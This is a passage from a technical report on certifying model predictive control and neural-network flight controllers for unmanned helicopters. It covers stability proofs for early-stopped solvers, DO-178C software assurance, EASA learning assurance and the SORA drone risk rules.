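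At η = 0.45, the solver converges when the state is held fixed, but the closed loop is unstable. With x held at 1 and a first guess of 0, the solver's commands are −0.90, −0.18, −0.76 and −0.30, approaching −0.5. When the plant moves, the poles are 0.61 and −1.31. From the same start, x goes from 1 to 0.10, 0.73, −0.43, 0.89, −0.96, 1.38 and −1.74, and the swings keep growing. Each solver step overshoots the optimum, the overshoot moves the plant, and the plant's movement shifts the optimum before the next step. A test of the solver on stored states would not reveal this instability.

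Two changes can restore stability, both among the mechanisms listed in *An Analysis of Closed-Loop Stability for Linear Model Predictive Control* (2020). One is more solver steps per cycle. With two steps at η = 0.45, the solver's distance factor becomes 0.64 and both poles have magnitude 0.8. The other is a shorter cycle, so that the plant moves less between updates. If the plant moves by gu in each cycle instead of u, the same calculation gives the condition

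η < 2/(4 + g).

At η = 0.45, the loop is stable if g is below about 0.44.

Since g can also represent an actuator that is stronger than expected, the condition also gives a gain margin, and the loop stays stable for g up to 2/η − 4. At η = 0.25 the solver reaches the exact answer in one step, and the margin is fourfold, as before. At η = 0.35 the solver removes 60% of its error per step and the closed loop is stable, but the gain can rise only by a factor of 1.7, or 4.7 dB, which is below the customary 6 dB. At η = 0.1 the gain can rise sixteenfold, but the loop then settles with a damped oscillation that the exact law does not have.

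So engineers can still analyse the loop even though early stopping removes the formula from state to command. The calculation worked because the solver's update is linear and fits on one line. A full-sized solver stores many numbers and clips some of them at limits, so engineers would have to find the matrix numerically, by changing each number slightly and recording the result. They can usually do this near a steady condition, well away from limits, and the margins they get mean the same thing as on a conventional aircraft.

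### Where local margins run out

These margins describe small deviations, and a controller that handles limits changes its behaviour when a limit becomes active. Take the unstable plant x⁺ = 2x + u, with u confined between −1 and 1, and the law u = −1.5x clipped to that range. Near zero, the closed-loop pole is 0.5 and the gain can double before the loop becomes unstable. From x = 0.9, x falls to 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3. From x = 1.1, even the largest permitted command is too weak, and x rises to 1.2, 1.4 and 1.8. The margin calculation does not show the boundary between these two outcomes, which is at x = 1.

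Actuators saturate under conventional controllers too, so this example counts against both kinds of controller. MPC adds many more switches, because a limit on any predicted state, even several steps ahead, can change the present command. A loop that is stable on each side of a switch can still become unstable when it switches repeatedly. Suppose one mode of a controller takes the state (a, b) to (2b, 0) and another takes it to (0, 2a). Either mode, used alone, brings every state to zero in two steps. Alternating between them takes (1, 0) to (0, 2), (4, 0), (0, 8) and so on, growing without limit. Stability margins computed separately for the two modes would not reveal this instability.

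Testing an optimiser at two conditions also doesn't guarantee how it will behave between them. With scheduled gains, an engineer wrote the interpolation rule, so the gains between two tested conditions are known and lie between the tested values. An optimiser, however, may steer an aircraft left around an obstacle if it approaches slightly left of centre, and right if it approaches slightly right of centre. The average of the two commands would steer the aircraft into the obstacle, and the optimiser's command jumps from left to right somewhere between the two positions.

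A Lipschitz constant, which bounds how fast the command can change with the state, would again justify interpolating between tests. For the exact scalar law the constant is 0.5, so with tests spaced 0.2 apart, no untested command differs from the nearest tested one by more than 0.05. Without such a bound, even a finer grid gives no guarantee about the commands between test points. Solver memory also enlarges the grid. Ten values for each of three aircraft states make 1,000 test points, and adding four remembered commands, at ten values each, raises the number to ten million.

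### Stability proofs that need no formula

Control theorists have a substantial reply. Basic MPC has no general stability guarantee and can make a plant diverge, as *Model predictive quantum control* (2025), which applies the method to quantum systems, points out. But designers can modify the optimisation problem so that stability follows from the problem itself. The standard modification has three ingredients, which Alsmeier and colleagues state in a form that also allows for disturbances:

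- a terminal set around the target, in which every plan must end;
- a terminal control law κ, written as a formula, that keeps the plant inside this set without breaking any limit;
- a terminal cost Φ that falls under κ by at least the cost ℓ of each step.

Suppose the solver has found the best plan from x₀, with commands u₀ to u_{N−1} and a predicted final state x_N in the terminal set. The controller applies u₀ and the plant moves to x₁. From there, the remaining commands u₁ to u_{N−1}, followed by κ(x_N), form a new plan that respects every limit and again ends in the terminal set. So if the problem has a solution at the start, it has one at every later step, a property called recursive feasibility.

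Now compare costs. Let V(x) be the cost of the best plan from x. The new plan costs

V(x₀) − ℓ(x₀, u₀) + [Φ(x_{N+1}) − Φ(x_N) + ℓ(x_N, κ(x_N))],

where x_{N+1} is the state that κ produces from x_N. The expression in brackets is zero or negative because of the condition on Φ. The best plan from x₁ can cost no more than this one, so

V(x₁) ≤ V(x₀) − ℓ(x₀, u₀).

The optimal cost falls at every step until the plant reaches the target, so it is a Lyapunov function, an energy-like quantity whose steady fall proves stability. The proof does not use a formula for the command as a function of the state. The only explicit control law in it is κ, which covers a small region and does not have to be used in flight.

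In the scalar example, let each step cost x² + u², with u between −1 and 1. Take κ = −x/2, the terminal set from −2 to 2, and Φ = 2x². Under κ, Φ falls by 1.5x² and the step costs 1.25x², so the condition holds. However, the guarantee covers only states within N + 2 of zero, because a plan of N steps cannot reach the terminal set from farther away. With N = 1 and x = 3.5, the problem has no solution, although commanding −1 repeatedly would bring the plant back. The conditions are also stricter than stability requires. With Φ = x², no terminal law satisfies them, yet when N = 1 and no limit is active, the controller still applies the stable law u = −x/2.

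Designers can avoid the terminal set by planning far enough ahead. *Model Predictive Control for Constrained Linear Positive Systems on Graphs* (2026) derives an explicit minimum horizon for linear plants whose states cannot become negative:

N > 2 + ln(γ − 1)/(ln γ − ln(γ − 1)).

Here γ bounds the optimal cost relative to a weighted sum of the states. The controller needs a horizon of three steps for γ = 2 and 23 steps for γ = 10. Aircraft are not in this class of plants, but the formula shows how quickly the necessary horizon can grow. *On the recursive feasibility and stability of MPC without terminal constraints* (2026) gives a performance guarantee for another such scheme. From a stated set of starting states, the total closed-loop cost is at most λ times the best achievable, where λ is a factor in the optimisation problem.

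These proofs assume that the solver finds the global optimum. *A Lyapunov Function for the Combined System-Optimizer Dynamics* (Zanelli, Tran-Dinh and Diehl, 2020) calls this point "somewhat unresolved", since practical solvers for nonlinear problems search locally. Two lines of work relax the assumption.

The first approach accepts any plan that respects the limits and improves on the shifted old plan. The cost of the accepted plan then falls at each step, whether or not the plan is optimal. *Iterative State- and Control-Dependent Model Predictive Control* (2026) uses this to prove stability when the solver is stopped early. The Lyapunov function now depends on the stored plan as well as the aircraft, so *Bayesian Risk-averse Model Predictive Control with Consistency and Stability Guarantees* (2025) treats the plant state and the warm start as one extended state. The approach works even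 when the optimal commands jump from one state to the next. Zanelli and colleagues object that common solvers pass through plans that break the limits before reaching an answer, so the improvement test is hard to enforce and may reject useful progress.

The second line of research, which also includes work by Liao-McPherson and colleagues, analyses the plant and solver as coupled systems, as in the scalar calculation above. Zanelli and colleagues prove that the combination is stable near the target if four conditions hold. The exact law must stabilise the plant, and the exact solution must be Lipschitz continuous. Each solver update must shrink the distance to that solution by a fixed factor, provided the guess starts close enough. The sampling time must also be short enough. Earlier proofs for the real-time iteration assumed that no limit became active anywhere in the region, whereas this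 proof allows limits to switch on and off. It does not account for model error or feedback delay.

Robust MPC deals with model error by planning within tightened limits. In the scheme that Alsmeier and colleagues use, a bounded error at one step can grow by a factor L at each later step, so the planner must hold back a larger reserve for later steps. For L = 1.2, the reserve is 7.4 times the one-step error after five steps and 187 times after 20. A long horizon therefore makes stability easier to prove but can leave a robust planner with almost no room. The resulting guarantee is also a different kind from a 6 dB margin. It covers every disturbance up to a stated size, including when limits are active, but not larger ones.

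A computed certificate may be less conservative. *Stability Certification for Approximate Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (2026) divides the set of starting states into smaller regions and bounds how far the controller falls short of the optimum in each. The method establishes practical stability, which means the state ends up near the target but doesn't necessarily reach it. The paper's example constructs the bounds from 165 samples per region, so the guarantee is statistical.

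### Do the proofs cover the autorotation controller?

The autorotation controller of Dalamagkidis and colleagues meets few of these assumptions, partly because of its task. The proofs concern convergence to a steady state. The middle of the descent has one, with a constant sink rate and rotor speed, so stability has its usual meaning there. The flare has no steady state, because it uses up the rotor's stored energy and ends at the ground. A proof for the flare would instead have to show that every permitted starting state leads to a touchdown below a stated sink rate without breaking a limit on the way.

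The cost function does not fit the Lyapunov argument either. That argument requires a step cost that grows with distance from the target, but the sink-rate penalty is zero for most of the descent. The problem has no terminal set, and no result shows that its horizon of less than half a second is long enough. A terminal condition that reserved some rotor energy for the last metre might have prevented the late rise in sink rate in the main simulated descent.

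The sampled convexity tests cannot rule out the solver reaching a false optimum, and the network may not have settled when a limit became active or the final braking began. The required command changes sharply at those moments, so the Lipschitz constant is large, if it exists at all, and the sampling time must be shortest there according to the theory. In the simulations, a higher command rate changed the path only at the transition into the final braking, which is consistent with the theory at least in direction.

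The autorotation controller's internal model omits the lag in the airflow through the rotor. *Nonlinear MPC for Feedback-Interconnected Systems* (2025) proves stability in a similar case, where an early-stopped solver plans with a reduced model. But the proof assumes that the exact law stabilises the reduced model, which nobody has shown for the autorotation controller. Robust MPC would need a bound on the model error, which Dalamagkidis and colleagues do not give.

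None of this shows that the controller is unsafe, and a designer could supply part of the missing proof. Suppose an explicit flare law provably lands the helicopter from a known set of states, and the optimiser must end every plan in that set. By the shifted-plan argument, if the model were exact, each cycle would begin with a complete safe landing available. The solver could improve on this landing or fall back on it. The proof would rest on a law that people can read, though that law would cover only the last part of the descent.

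### Adaptive control, an earlier dispute

Certification specialists had a similar argument over adaptive control, in which the controller adjusts its own parameters in flight. The X-15 research aircraft carried an adaptive system in the 1960s, and Rushby attributes its fatal crash to adaptive control. He lists three further obstacles. The controller and the adaptation mechanism share the task and can interfere with each other. Engineers cannot verify stability against a model that the aircraft learns in flight. Finally, the software is not a deterministic implementation of a fixed algorithm.

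Rushby thinks advanced control theory could overcome the first two. One approach he outlines is to prove that the conventional part keeps the aircraft stable if the adaptation stays small, and that the adaptation stays small if the conventional part behaves well. The coupled proofs for plant and solver have much the same structure. His colleague Ashish Tiwari had already used Lyapunov functions to verify properties of one adaptive scheme by machine.

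Stability proofs have not so far been enough to get adaptive flight controllers certified. Konatala, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Verification & Validation (V&V) of Reinforcement Learning based Online Adaptive Flight Control*, report that the US Federal Aviation Administration had not certified any adaptive flight control system for use in national airspace. They flew a Cessna Citation II, fitted with an experimental fly-by-wire system, using a controller that learns a local model of the aircraft and updates its own feedback law. Because there were no established analytical methods for judging such a controller, they relied on simulation and staged testing before flight. They checked 11 of their 15 design requirements but not disturbance rejection, quality of response, handling qualities or tolerance of engine failure, although the main reason for making the controller adaptive was to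 cope with unforeseen faults.

When MPC uses a fixed model, engineers can verify stability against that model before flight, which largely removes Rushby's second obstacle. The first remains whenever the solver stops early, and the coupled proofs address it under conditions that an applicant would have to check for the particular aircraft. The third depends on how the solver stops. A solver that always takes the same number of steps produces the same command from the same measurements and stored plan, but if it stops at a time limit, a delay elsewhere in the computer can change the command.

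## How is flight software assured, and where does the process fail?

A stability proof applies to equations, but the aircraft flies with a program that someone has written, compiled and loaded onto a particular processor. Design assurance is the process of showing that this program does what its designers specified. The usual standard for airborne software is DO-178C, which RTCA in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe developed together. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) accept it as a means of compliance.

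Software does not wear out, and an error in it produces the same failure whenever the same conditions recur. DO-178C therefore sets objectives for preventing errors during development and finding those that remain, rather than for estimating how often a program will fail.

### One requirement, followed to the end

Suppose a small unmanned helicopter has a conventional autorotation controller made of written rules. One requirement on the aircraft is that, after an engine failure, the main rotor must not exceed 110% of its normal speed. Engineers assign part of this job to the software as a high-level requirement: above 105%, raise the collective pitch in proportion to the excess. A low-level requirement adds the detail a programmer needs, which is 0.5 degrees for each percentage point above 105, up to 2.5 degrees. The code is short:

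```
pitch = base_pitch
if engine_failed and rotor_speed > 105:
    pitch = base_pitch + min(0.5 * (rotor_speed - 105), 2.5)
```

Testers derive their tests from the requirements, not the code. For example, they check that with a failed engine, a rotor speed of 107% adds 1 degree, 112% adds 2.5 degrees, not 3.5, and 104% adds nothing. Other tests use abnormal inputs, such as a negative rotor speed from a broken sensor.

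Trace links connect each requirement to the more detailed requirements below it, then to lines of code and to tests. *Framework for Certification of AI-Based Systems* (Gariel, Shimanuki et al., 2023) describes the principle as tracing every line of code to a requirement and every requirement to code. A gap in this tracing shows that a required function is missing or that the software contains code no requirement calls for.

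Structural coverage then checks how thorough the tests were. Engineers run the requirement-based tests and record which parts of the code they exercised. Any unexercised part means that a test is missing, a requirement is missing, or the code should not be there. How much coverage an applicant must show depends on the software level, which follows from the worst effect an error could have:

| Level | Worst effect of an error | Objectives | Structural coverage |
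|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | Each condition shown to change the outcome by itself |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | Each decision takes both outcomes |
| C | Major | 62 | Every statement runs |
| D | Minor | 26 | None |
| E | No safety effect | 0 | None |

In the example, one test with a failed engine and a speed of 107% runs every statement, which is enough for level C. Level B needs a second test in which the "if" is false. Level A needs three tests: a failed engine at 107%, a working engine at 107%, and a failed engine at 104%. Comparing the first test with each of the others shows that each condition affects the result. At level D the applicant doesn't have to trace the code, and mostly has to show that the program meets its high-level requirements.

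Engineers must also establish the worst-case execution time, the longest the code can take on the flight processor. For these three lines, they can count the instructions on the longest path, although caches and interrupts make the resulting time less certain on modern processors.

Software can pass all of these checks while implementing a bad rule. The designers of the autorotation controller found that a sudden rise in collective pitch can at first speed the rotor up if the helicopter is falling fast. The three lines would still pass every test, because they do what the low-level requirement specifies. Whether the requirement itself protects the rotor is checked in the system-level process, for which the usual standard is ARP4754, and in simulation and flight tests. For an implicit control law, the question is therefore partly whether the software process or the system-level process has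 to provide the assurance.

### The same steps for a solver

If the neural network that Dalamagkidis and colleagues used as a solver replaces the rule, a suitable high-level requirement would be that the software returns commands within a stated tolerance of the optimum for every permitted state. Testers can check this on the ground against a slower, independent solver. The low-level requirements are the update equations, which take up a few lines of code, and each line traces to a term in an equation. A simple unit test checks that, in the scalar example with x = 1 and γ = 0.1, a guess of −0.4 becomes −0.44 after one iteration.

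So the solver's code can go through DO-178C much as any other numerical code does. But two of the steps reveal less than before.

The first weakness is that tests with full code coverage can still leave most of the controller's behavior untested. The same line of code clips every planned command, so three tests, with values below, inside and above the allowed range, are enough to exercise it. In flight, each command in a plan can be at its lower limit, at its upper limit or in between. This gives 81 combinations for a four-step plan and 59,049 for a ten-step plan, and the controller behaves differently in each.

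Traceability also provides somewhat weaker assurance for the solver. In the conventional program, the overspeed requirement traced to a line that set the blade angle. In the solver, it traces to a line that defines a limit, and the search sets the blade angle by weighing that limit against the stall limit, the cost function and the model. The designers' original overspeed limit was faulty, but it would still have traced perfectly to the requirement.

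DO-178C defines a derived requirement as one that does not follow directly from a higher-level requirement, and engineers must pass such requirements to the people who assess the safety of the whole system. The step size γ, the length of the horizon and the scaling constant found by trial and error would probably all be derived requirements. An assessor can easily judge the effect of changing 105 to 106 in the conventional rule, but needs a closed-loop analysis or many simulated descents to judge a change in γ.

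### The same steps for a trained network

A trained network consists of code and weights. The code is a loop that multiplies inputs by weights, adds the products and replaces negative sums with zero. It has clear requirements, and engineers can trace and test it in the usual way. Gariel and colleagues, who worked on aircraft detection at Xwing, separate runtime requirements, including latency and freedom from execution errors, from requirements on how well the network performs. They expect traditional methods to handle the runtime requirements.

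Coverage of this code means almost nothing. Take the network from the first section that reproduces the three-piece law exactly:

u = 1 − max(0, 1 + x/2) + max(0, x/2 − 1).

At x = 0 the first node is positive and the second is negative, so a single test runs the loop and takes both branches of "max". The correct answer is u = 0. But the weights multiply x, so at x = 0 their values don't affect the result. If someone reversed the sign of both weights, the test would still pass with full coverage, but at x = 1 the controller would command 0.5 instead of −0.5 and increase the error.

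Requiring tests to switch every node on and off does not help much. Here, the tests x = 3 and x = −3 do that without reaching the middle piece of the law. A network with eleven such nodes, the number in the glider controller's hidden layers, has up to 2,048 patterns of active nodes, but a few tests could still switch every node on and off.

DO-178C covers data that changes what a program does without changing its code. It calls these data parameter data items, and an applicant must verify that the file holding them is correct and complete. If the file contains a rotor-speed threshold of 105, an inspector can compare that number with a requirement. If it contains a trained network's weight of 0.3172, the inspector can compare it only with the output of the training run. That comparison can show that the file wasn't corrupted, but the inspector has no requirement that would justify 0.3172 over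 0.3 or −2.

Gariel and colleagues conclude that the DO-178 process "breaks down" when requirements do not flow down to explicit lines of code. They propose instead tracking how the network was produced: the training code, the initial weights, the training data and the code that runs in flight. For a network that copies an MPC controller, the record would also have to include the solver that generated the training commands, its settings and its model of the aircraft. This record makes the network reproducible and helps accident investigators, but it links the weights only to their origin, which is weaker than linking them to a purpose.

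This failure occurs only with trained weights at the higher software levels. In the three-piece network, every number comes from the optimal gain or a command limit, so a trace link for each would be easy to write. At level D, where the standard requires neither structural coverage nor traces to code, an applicant could test even a large trained network against its high-level requirements.

### Bounding the solver's running time

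The trained network has a more predictable execution time than a solver. The glider network performs 65 multiplications for every command, whatever the state of the aircraft. A solver's running time is the time per iteration multiplied by the number of iterations. Conventional analysis can bound the time per iteration, but the number of iterations depends on the problem and the starting guess. Castillo and colleagues list this uncertainty among the main difficulties of running MPC on small devices, and add that upper bounds exist but tend to be conservative.

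The scalar example shows how such a bound works. With a step size of 0.1, each iteration leaves at most 60% of the distance to the optimum, and clipping the result to the range −1 to 1 cannot increase that distance. The guess and the optimum both lie in this range, so they start at most 2 apart. After k iterations the error is at most

2 × 0.6ᵏ,

which falls below 0.01 at k = 11. Eleven iterations are therefore enough for every state and every starting guess. In steady flight a warm start might begin only 0.03 from the optimum and need three iterations, so the processor must have almost four times the capacity that it normally uses.

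The same argument covers any convex quadratic cost with limits on the commands alone. Let L and μ be the largest and smallest curvature of the cost, and κ = L/μ their ratio. A gradient step of size 1/L leaves at most a fraction 1 − 1/κ of the distance, so the number of iterations needed to reduce an initial distance D to a tolerance ε is at most

ln(D/ε) / −ln(1 − 1/κ), rounded up.

For D/ε = 200, this gives 51 iterations when κ = 10 and 528 when κ = 100. The bounds for faster gradient methods grow roughly with the square root of κ. Limits on predicted states, such as the rotor speed three steps ahead, make a bound harder to obtain because moving a guess back inside those limits can require solving another optimisation problem.

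If the problem isn't convex, there is generally no useful bound on the number of iterations. The convergence proof for the autorotation controller's network doesn't give one even for convex problems. The designers measured 190 microseconds per iteration on a desktop processor, so the figure is not a worst case. At that speed, 500 iterations take 95 of the 100 milliseconds between commands. If cache misses made each iteration 10% slower, all 500 would take 104.5 milliseconds and miss the deadline.

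A designer must therefore specify what the controller does when it runs out of time. It can send its latest guess, which in the autorotation design respects the actuator's range but may violate the stall or overspeed limit. It can send the second command of the previous plan, which is based on an older measurement and the model's prediction of what has happened since. Or it can hand over to a simpler backup law. Engineers can trace and test each of these responses as an ordinary software requirement, along with the response to a problem that has no solution.

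Stopping after a fixed number of iterations is simpler to certify because the running time then has a conventional worst case. Certification still needs a bound on how far the command may be from the optimum, which the formulas above give for convex problems. Too few iterations can still destabilise the aircraft, as the closed-loop calculation in the previous section showed, so both the stability and timing analyses should account for the number of iterations.

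### What a bound on the error is worth

Castillo and colleagues argue that industry and regulators have largely accepted MPC solvers because mathematicians have proved how far a solver's answer can be from the ideal command. They conclude that a neural network replacing the solver needs a similar guarantee. Their account of how the solvers gained trust is general and includes no example from aviation.

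The logic is sound within limits. A small error in the command has a small effect on the aircraft when, for example, the plant is the scalar system x⁺ = x + u and the exact law is u = −x/2. If the solver error is at most 0.01, the deviation halves at each step, give or take 0.01, and ends up within 0.02 of zero.

For the unstable plant x⁺ = 2x + u with commands between −1 and 1, the effect can be much larger. From x = 0.995 the exact command is −1, and x falls to 0.99, 0.98 and 0.96. If a solver error of 0.01 makes each command −0.99 instead, x rises to 1.00, 1.01 and 1.03, and control is lost once x exceeds 1 because no permitted command can bring it back. The bound is still useful because a designer can use it to calculate that the limit of the safe region has dropped from 1 to 0.99, and keep the aircraft inside it. That calculation depends on the plant as well as the solver, so certifying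 the solver alone would not supply it.

### EASA's learning assurance

In 2019 SAE International, which publishes ARP4754, and EUROCAE formed a joint committee on artificial intelligence. Its first publication, *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems*, examined how and why existing standards "cannot be reliably used" for such systems. The committee later summarised the result as three differences between conventional engineering and machine learning. Conventional engineering starts from knowledge written down as requirements and models, while machine learning starts from data. Conventional software is designed so that people can understand and audit it, but they cannot directly understand the design of a trained model. Conventional source code traces to functional requirements, whereas the detailed design that a training algorithm produces does not.

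EASA calls its approach learning assurance. In Issue 02 of its Concept Paper on machine learning, published in March 2024, EASA defines this as the planned actions that show, with adequate confidence, that "errors in a data-driven learning process have been identified and corrected". The trained component must then meet its requirements, generalise to new data, and remain robust.

Engineers often draw conventional development as a V. Requirements become more detailed down the left side, and tests cover larger and larger parts of the system up the right side. EASA traces its extension of this diagram to a joint project on neural networks in 2020. The W-shaped process adds a second V:

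1. Engineers write requirements for the component, including requirements on its data.
2. They collect and prepare the data, train the model, and verify the trained model.
3. They convert the model into the software or hardware that will run on the aircraft.
4. They verify this final version, since the conversion may have changed its behaviour, and check it against the original requirements.

The process relies on an operational design domain, a list of the conditions the component must handle, with a range for each. It also requires three independent data sets: one for training, one for tuning during development, and one for the final test.

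Some of this is easier for a network trained to copy an MPC controller than for the camera systems that dominate EASA's examples. The network's operational design domain consists mostly of physical quantities, such as sink rate, height and rotor speed. EASA lets the range of one quantity depend on the value of another, so the domain can reflect how the acceptable sink rate changes with height during a descent. Still, *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026), from researchers at the German Aerospace Center, finds that EASA gives developers no further guidance on defining these domains. An applicant whose solver uses a warm start would also have to decide which stored plans belong in the domain.

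Labelled data are also plentiful, because the original solver can supply the right command for any state. Castillo and colleagues define a training set as complete if, for every state in the operating region, it contains a nearby state for which the MPC command differs by no more than a set amount. Networks trained on such sets were four times as accurate as those trained conventionally. Raw operating data contain mostly common states, so a network trained on them may do worst in rare states, which are the only ones in which an emergency controller operates. However, the definition covers only the data and the original controller, so it does not limit what the network does between training states.

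A flight controller's earlier commands affect the states it meets later, whereas a runway detector's outputs have much less effect on its later inputs. An independent test set recorded under the original MPC controller therefore represents flights under that controller, and the network that copies it may steer the aircraft into states the set does not contain. For the tilting-propeller drone in the second section, closer agreement on test data did not mean better tracking in flight. For a controller, the final test would have to include flights or simulations with the network in the loop.

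When a network serves only as the prediction model inside MPC, learning assurance covers the network and conventional assurance covers the solver around it. The applicant must then work out from the control analysis how accurate the predictions need to be for the commands to be safe, because the learning process cannot establish this.

EASA also limits where applicants may use the method. Under Issue 02, it will initially accept supervised learning, which trains on examples with known answers, only in components without level A or B items. For unsupervised learning, which has no such answers, it will initially accept only level D. A second scale rates the system's authority. Level 1 systems assist a person, and Level 2 systems can act by themselves while a person oversees them and can override them at any time. A person on the ground has only seconds to intervene after a helicopter's engine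 fails, so the autorotation controller would probably count as Level 3, advanced automation, which Issue 02 does not cover.

### Where the rules stand in December 2026

None of the new documents yet gives an applicant a finished route to approval.

EASA published its first formal proposal on AI, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. EASA describes it as detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, written in response to the European Union's AI Act. According to the notice reproduced in Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open*, the proposal covers supervised and unsupervised learning at Levels 1 and 2, with reinforcement learning and knowledge-based methods to follow. Comments closed in March 2026. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported in September that EASA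 had not yet responded to the comments, and that a second proposal would apply the general framework to individual areas of aviation.

On 3 June 2026 EASA (2026) released Proposed Issue 03 of the Concept Paper and took comments until 12 August. This version adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and Level 3 systems, including those that operate with no person present. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an unsigned summary of the proposal's opening chapters, describes the declared operating conditions as a "proxy" for traceability. The applicant shows that the system stayed within conditions for which its performance is known, instead of explaining an output by a rule.

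The same summary describes a credit for net safety benefit, which could lower the required assurance level by one step for a system that demonstrably makes flying safer, but never for the most catastrophic failures. An emergency landing controller would be a good candidate because the helicopter is likely to crash without it. An applicant would still have to account for false alarms that trigger a landing when nothing is wrong.

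The joint SAE and EUROCAE standard will be called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), an August presentation to the FAA, described a draft that covered aircraft with and without crew. The draft applied only to models that learn from labelled examples before deployment and stay fixed afterwards, and only up to level C. The first ballot had produced about 1,800 comments, and the committee was aiming to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page now lists the standard as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026. An analysis of what reinforcement learning would require is due in June 2027.

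The draft treats safety in machine learning as "synonymous with performance at thresholds and error acceptance". That works well for a detector, because an authority can set an acceptable rate of missed aircraft, but the acceptable error for a controller depends on the state. In the unstable example, an error of 0.01 is harmless near zero and fatal near x = 1, so an average over a test set could hide the fatal errors.

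Most of the controllers discussed here are deterministic, although EUROCAE describes its group's purpose partly in terms of the "fundamentally non-deterministic qualities" of AI systems. A network with fixed weights always returns the same output for the same input. So does a solver with a fixed iteration count, if its stored plan is also the same. The difficulty is predicting the output across all inputs.

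The FAA has relied more on industry standards. Its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, published in 2024, favours introducing AI gradually, starting with lower-risk uses. It distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed after training, from "learning" AI, which changes in service. A trained copy of an MPC controller would count as learned. The solver network fits neither category, because its internal values change many times a second while its equations and coefficients stay the same.

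### A network with nothing to learn from

Learning assurance is a poor fit for that solver network because none of the network's coefficients come from training. There is no learning process to examine for errors, no training set to check for completeness, and no generalisation from examples. Most of the first V of the W-shaped process would therefore not apply, but the operational design domain, the robustness tests and the checks on the final software would still be useful.

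The three contrasts in the industry's gap analysis do not apply to the solver network either. It starts from written knowledge, people designed it, and its code traces to equations. Under Issue 02, the existing standards cover items without a machine-learning model, so on a plain reading the solver network is conventional software under DO-178C, despite its name. This is probably the right treatment for the code, but it leaves out the evidence that matters most for this controller, namely whether the model matches the helicopter, whether the problem is convex, and whether the network settles in time. Under DO-178C, these would be questions about requirements for the system-level process, which contains no specific method for answering them.

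Issue 03 may offer a better fit through symbolic AI, which EASA also calls logic- and knowledge-based AI. Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* presents EASA's classification, which places "search and optimisation methods" in this family. According to the unsigned summary, Issue 03 proposes assuring symbolic AI separately, by examining whether the knowledge base is correct and complete. In MPC the knowledge base would be the model, the cost function and the limits, so an assessor would examine the estimated rotor inertia as carefully as other assessors examine training data. This would address the model's validity, but convergence and timing would still need the numerical analysis described above.

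It is less clear whether European law counts such a controller as AI. The European Commission's non-binding *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) list search and optimisation among the knowledge-based techniques that can make a system AI. But they exclude systems that accelerate or approximate well-established optimisation methods, including learned models that approximate functions in optimisation problems "while maintaining performance". They also exclude a chess program that searches ahead and scores positions without learning from data, and MPC works in much the same way. ICCL's *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* points out a related tension, since the guidelines elsewhere give optimising a cost function as an example of an AI system's objective.

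An applicant could not count on the exclusion covering a trained copy of an MPC controller, the type of controller that fits DO-178C worst. A literal reading might include it, but the Commission's examples are weather models and satellite bandwidth, and it warns against applying the definition mechanically. A flight controller outside the AI Act would still have to meet aviation safety rules. For now, EASA can agree special terms with an applicant in a Certification Review Item, a formal record for a single project, and it intends its Concept Paper to inform such agreements. An applicant with a solver network could use one to agree in advance what evidence of convergence EASA would accept.

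## What do the rules for unmanned aircraft ask for?

Many drone operators never have to produce the development evidence that DO-178C calls for. In the European Union, the amount of evidence required about a drone's controller depends mainly on how many people a crash could endanger. A small helicopter may need almost no evidence to fly over farmland but a type certificate to fly over a city centre with the same controller.

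### The three European categories

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2019) sorts drone flights into open, specific and certified categories. Flights in the open category need no authorisation, and nobody examines the drone's control law. The drone must weigh less than 25 kg, and the pilot must normally keep it in sight and below 120 m. Subcategories A1 to A3 set how close it may come to people, and none of them allows a 3 kg drone to fly over bystanders.

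The certified category includes drones that carry people, or that carry dangerous goods posing a high risk to others. Authorities treat these drones much like crewed aircraft and require a type certificate, so certification starts from the conventional stability analysis and software assurance.

Flights between these two extremes belong to the specific category. The operator usually needs an authorisation from the national aviation authority and supports the application with a risk assessment. JARUS, an international group of aviation authorities, developed the standard method, the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA). In September 2025 EASA's *ED Decision 2025/018/R* (2025) introduced edition 2.5 and left edition 2.0 in force.

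### From ground risk to assurance level

EASA's *Acceptable Means of Compliance and Guidance Material to Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2025) contains the European text of SORA 2.5, which sets a target of fewer than one death on the ground per million flight hours. For collisions with crewed aircraft, the target is fewer than one per 10 million flight hours where pilots mostly watch for each other, and fewer than one per billion where air traffic control keeps aircraft apart.

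SORA considers a flight out of control when the outcome "highly relies on providence" or when no contingency procedure can handle the situation. EASA gives loss of propulsion as an example. By this definition, an autorotation after an engine failure begins after control has already been lost. The normal flight controller therefore affects how often control is lost, and an emergency controller how much harm follows.

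The operator first describes the operation (step 1) and then finds the intrinsic ground risk class (step 2) from the drone's size and maximum speed and the highest population density below. For the three smallest sizes, the classes are:

| People per km², below | Up to 1 m and 25 m/s | Up to 3 m and 35 m/s | Up to 8 m and 75 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled area, no bystanders | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 5 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
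| 50 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| 500 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| 5,000 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| 50,000 | 6 | 7 | 8 |

Each point represents roughly a tenfold change in risk. In step 3, the operator can subtract points for mitigations. If buildings shelter most people, the operator can subtract one point, or two by also restricting flying times. Choosing places and times with fewer people subtracts one or two points, and watching the ground and steering away from people subtracts one. The M2 mitigation, which reduces the effects of the impact, subtracts one point at medium robustness and two at high. If the final class is still above 7, the flight belongs in the certified category.

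Steps 4 to 6 deal with the risk of colliding with crewed aircraft. The air risk class runs from a, where crewed aircraft are almost never present, to d. Keeping the drone in sight lowers the class by one, though never to a. A drone flying beyond sight in classes b to d needs a way to detect and avoid other traffic.

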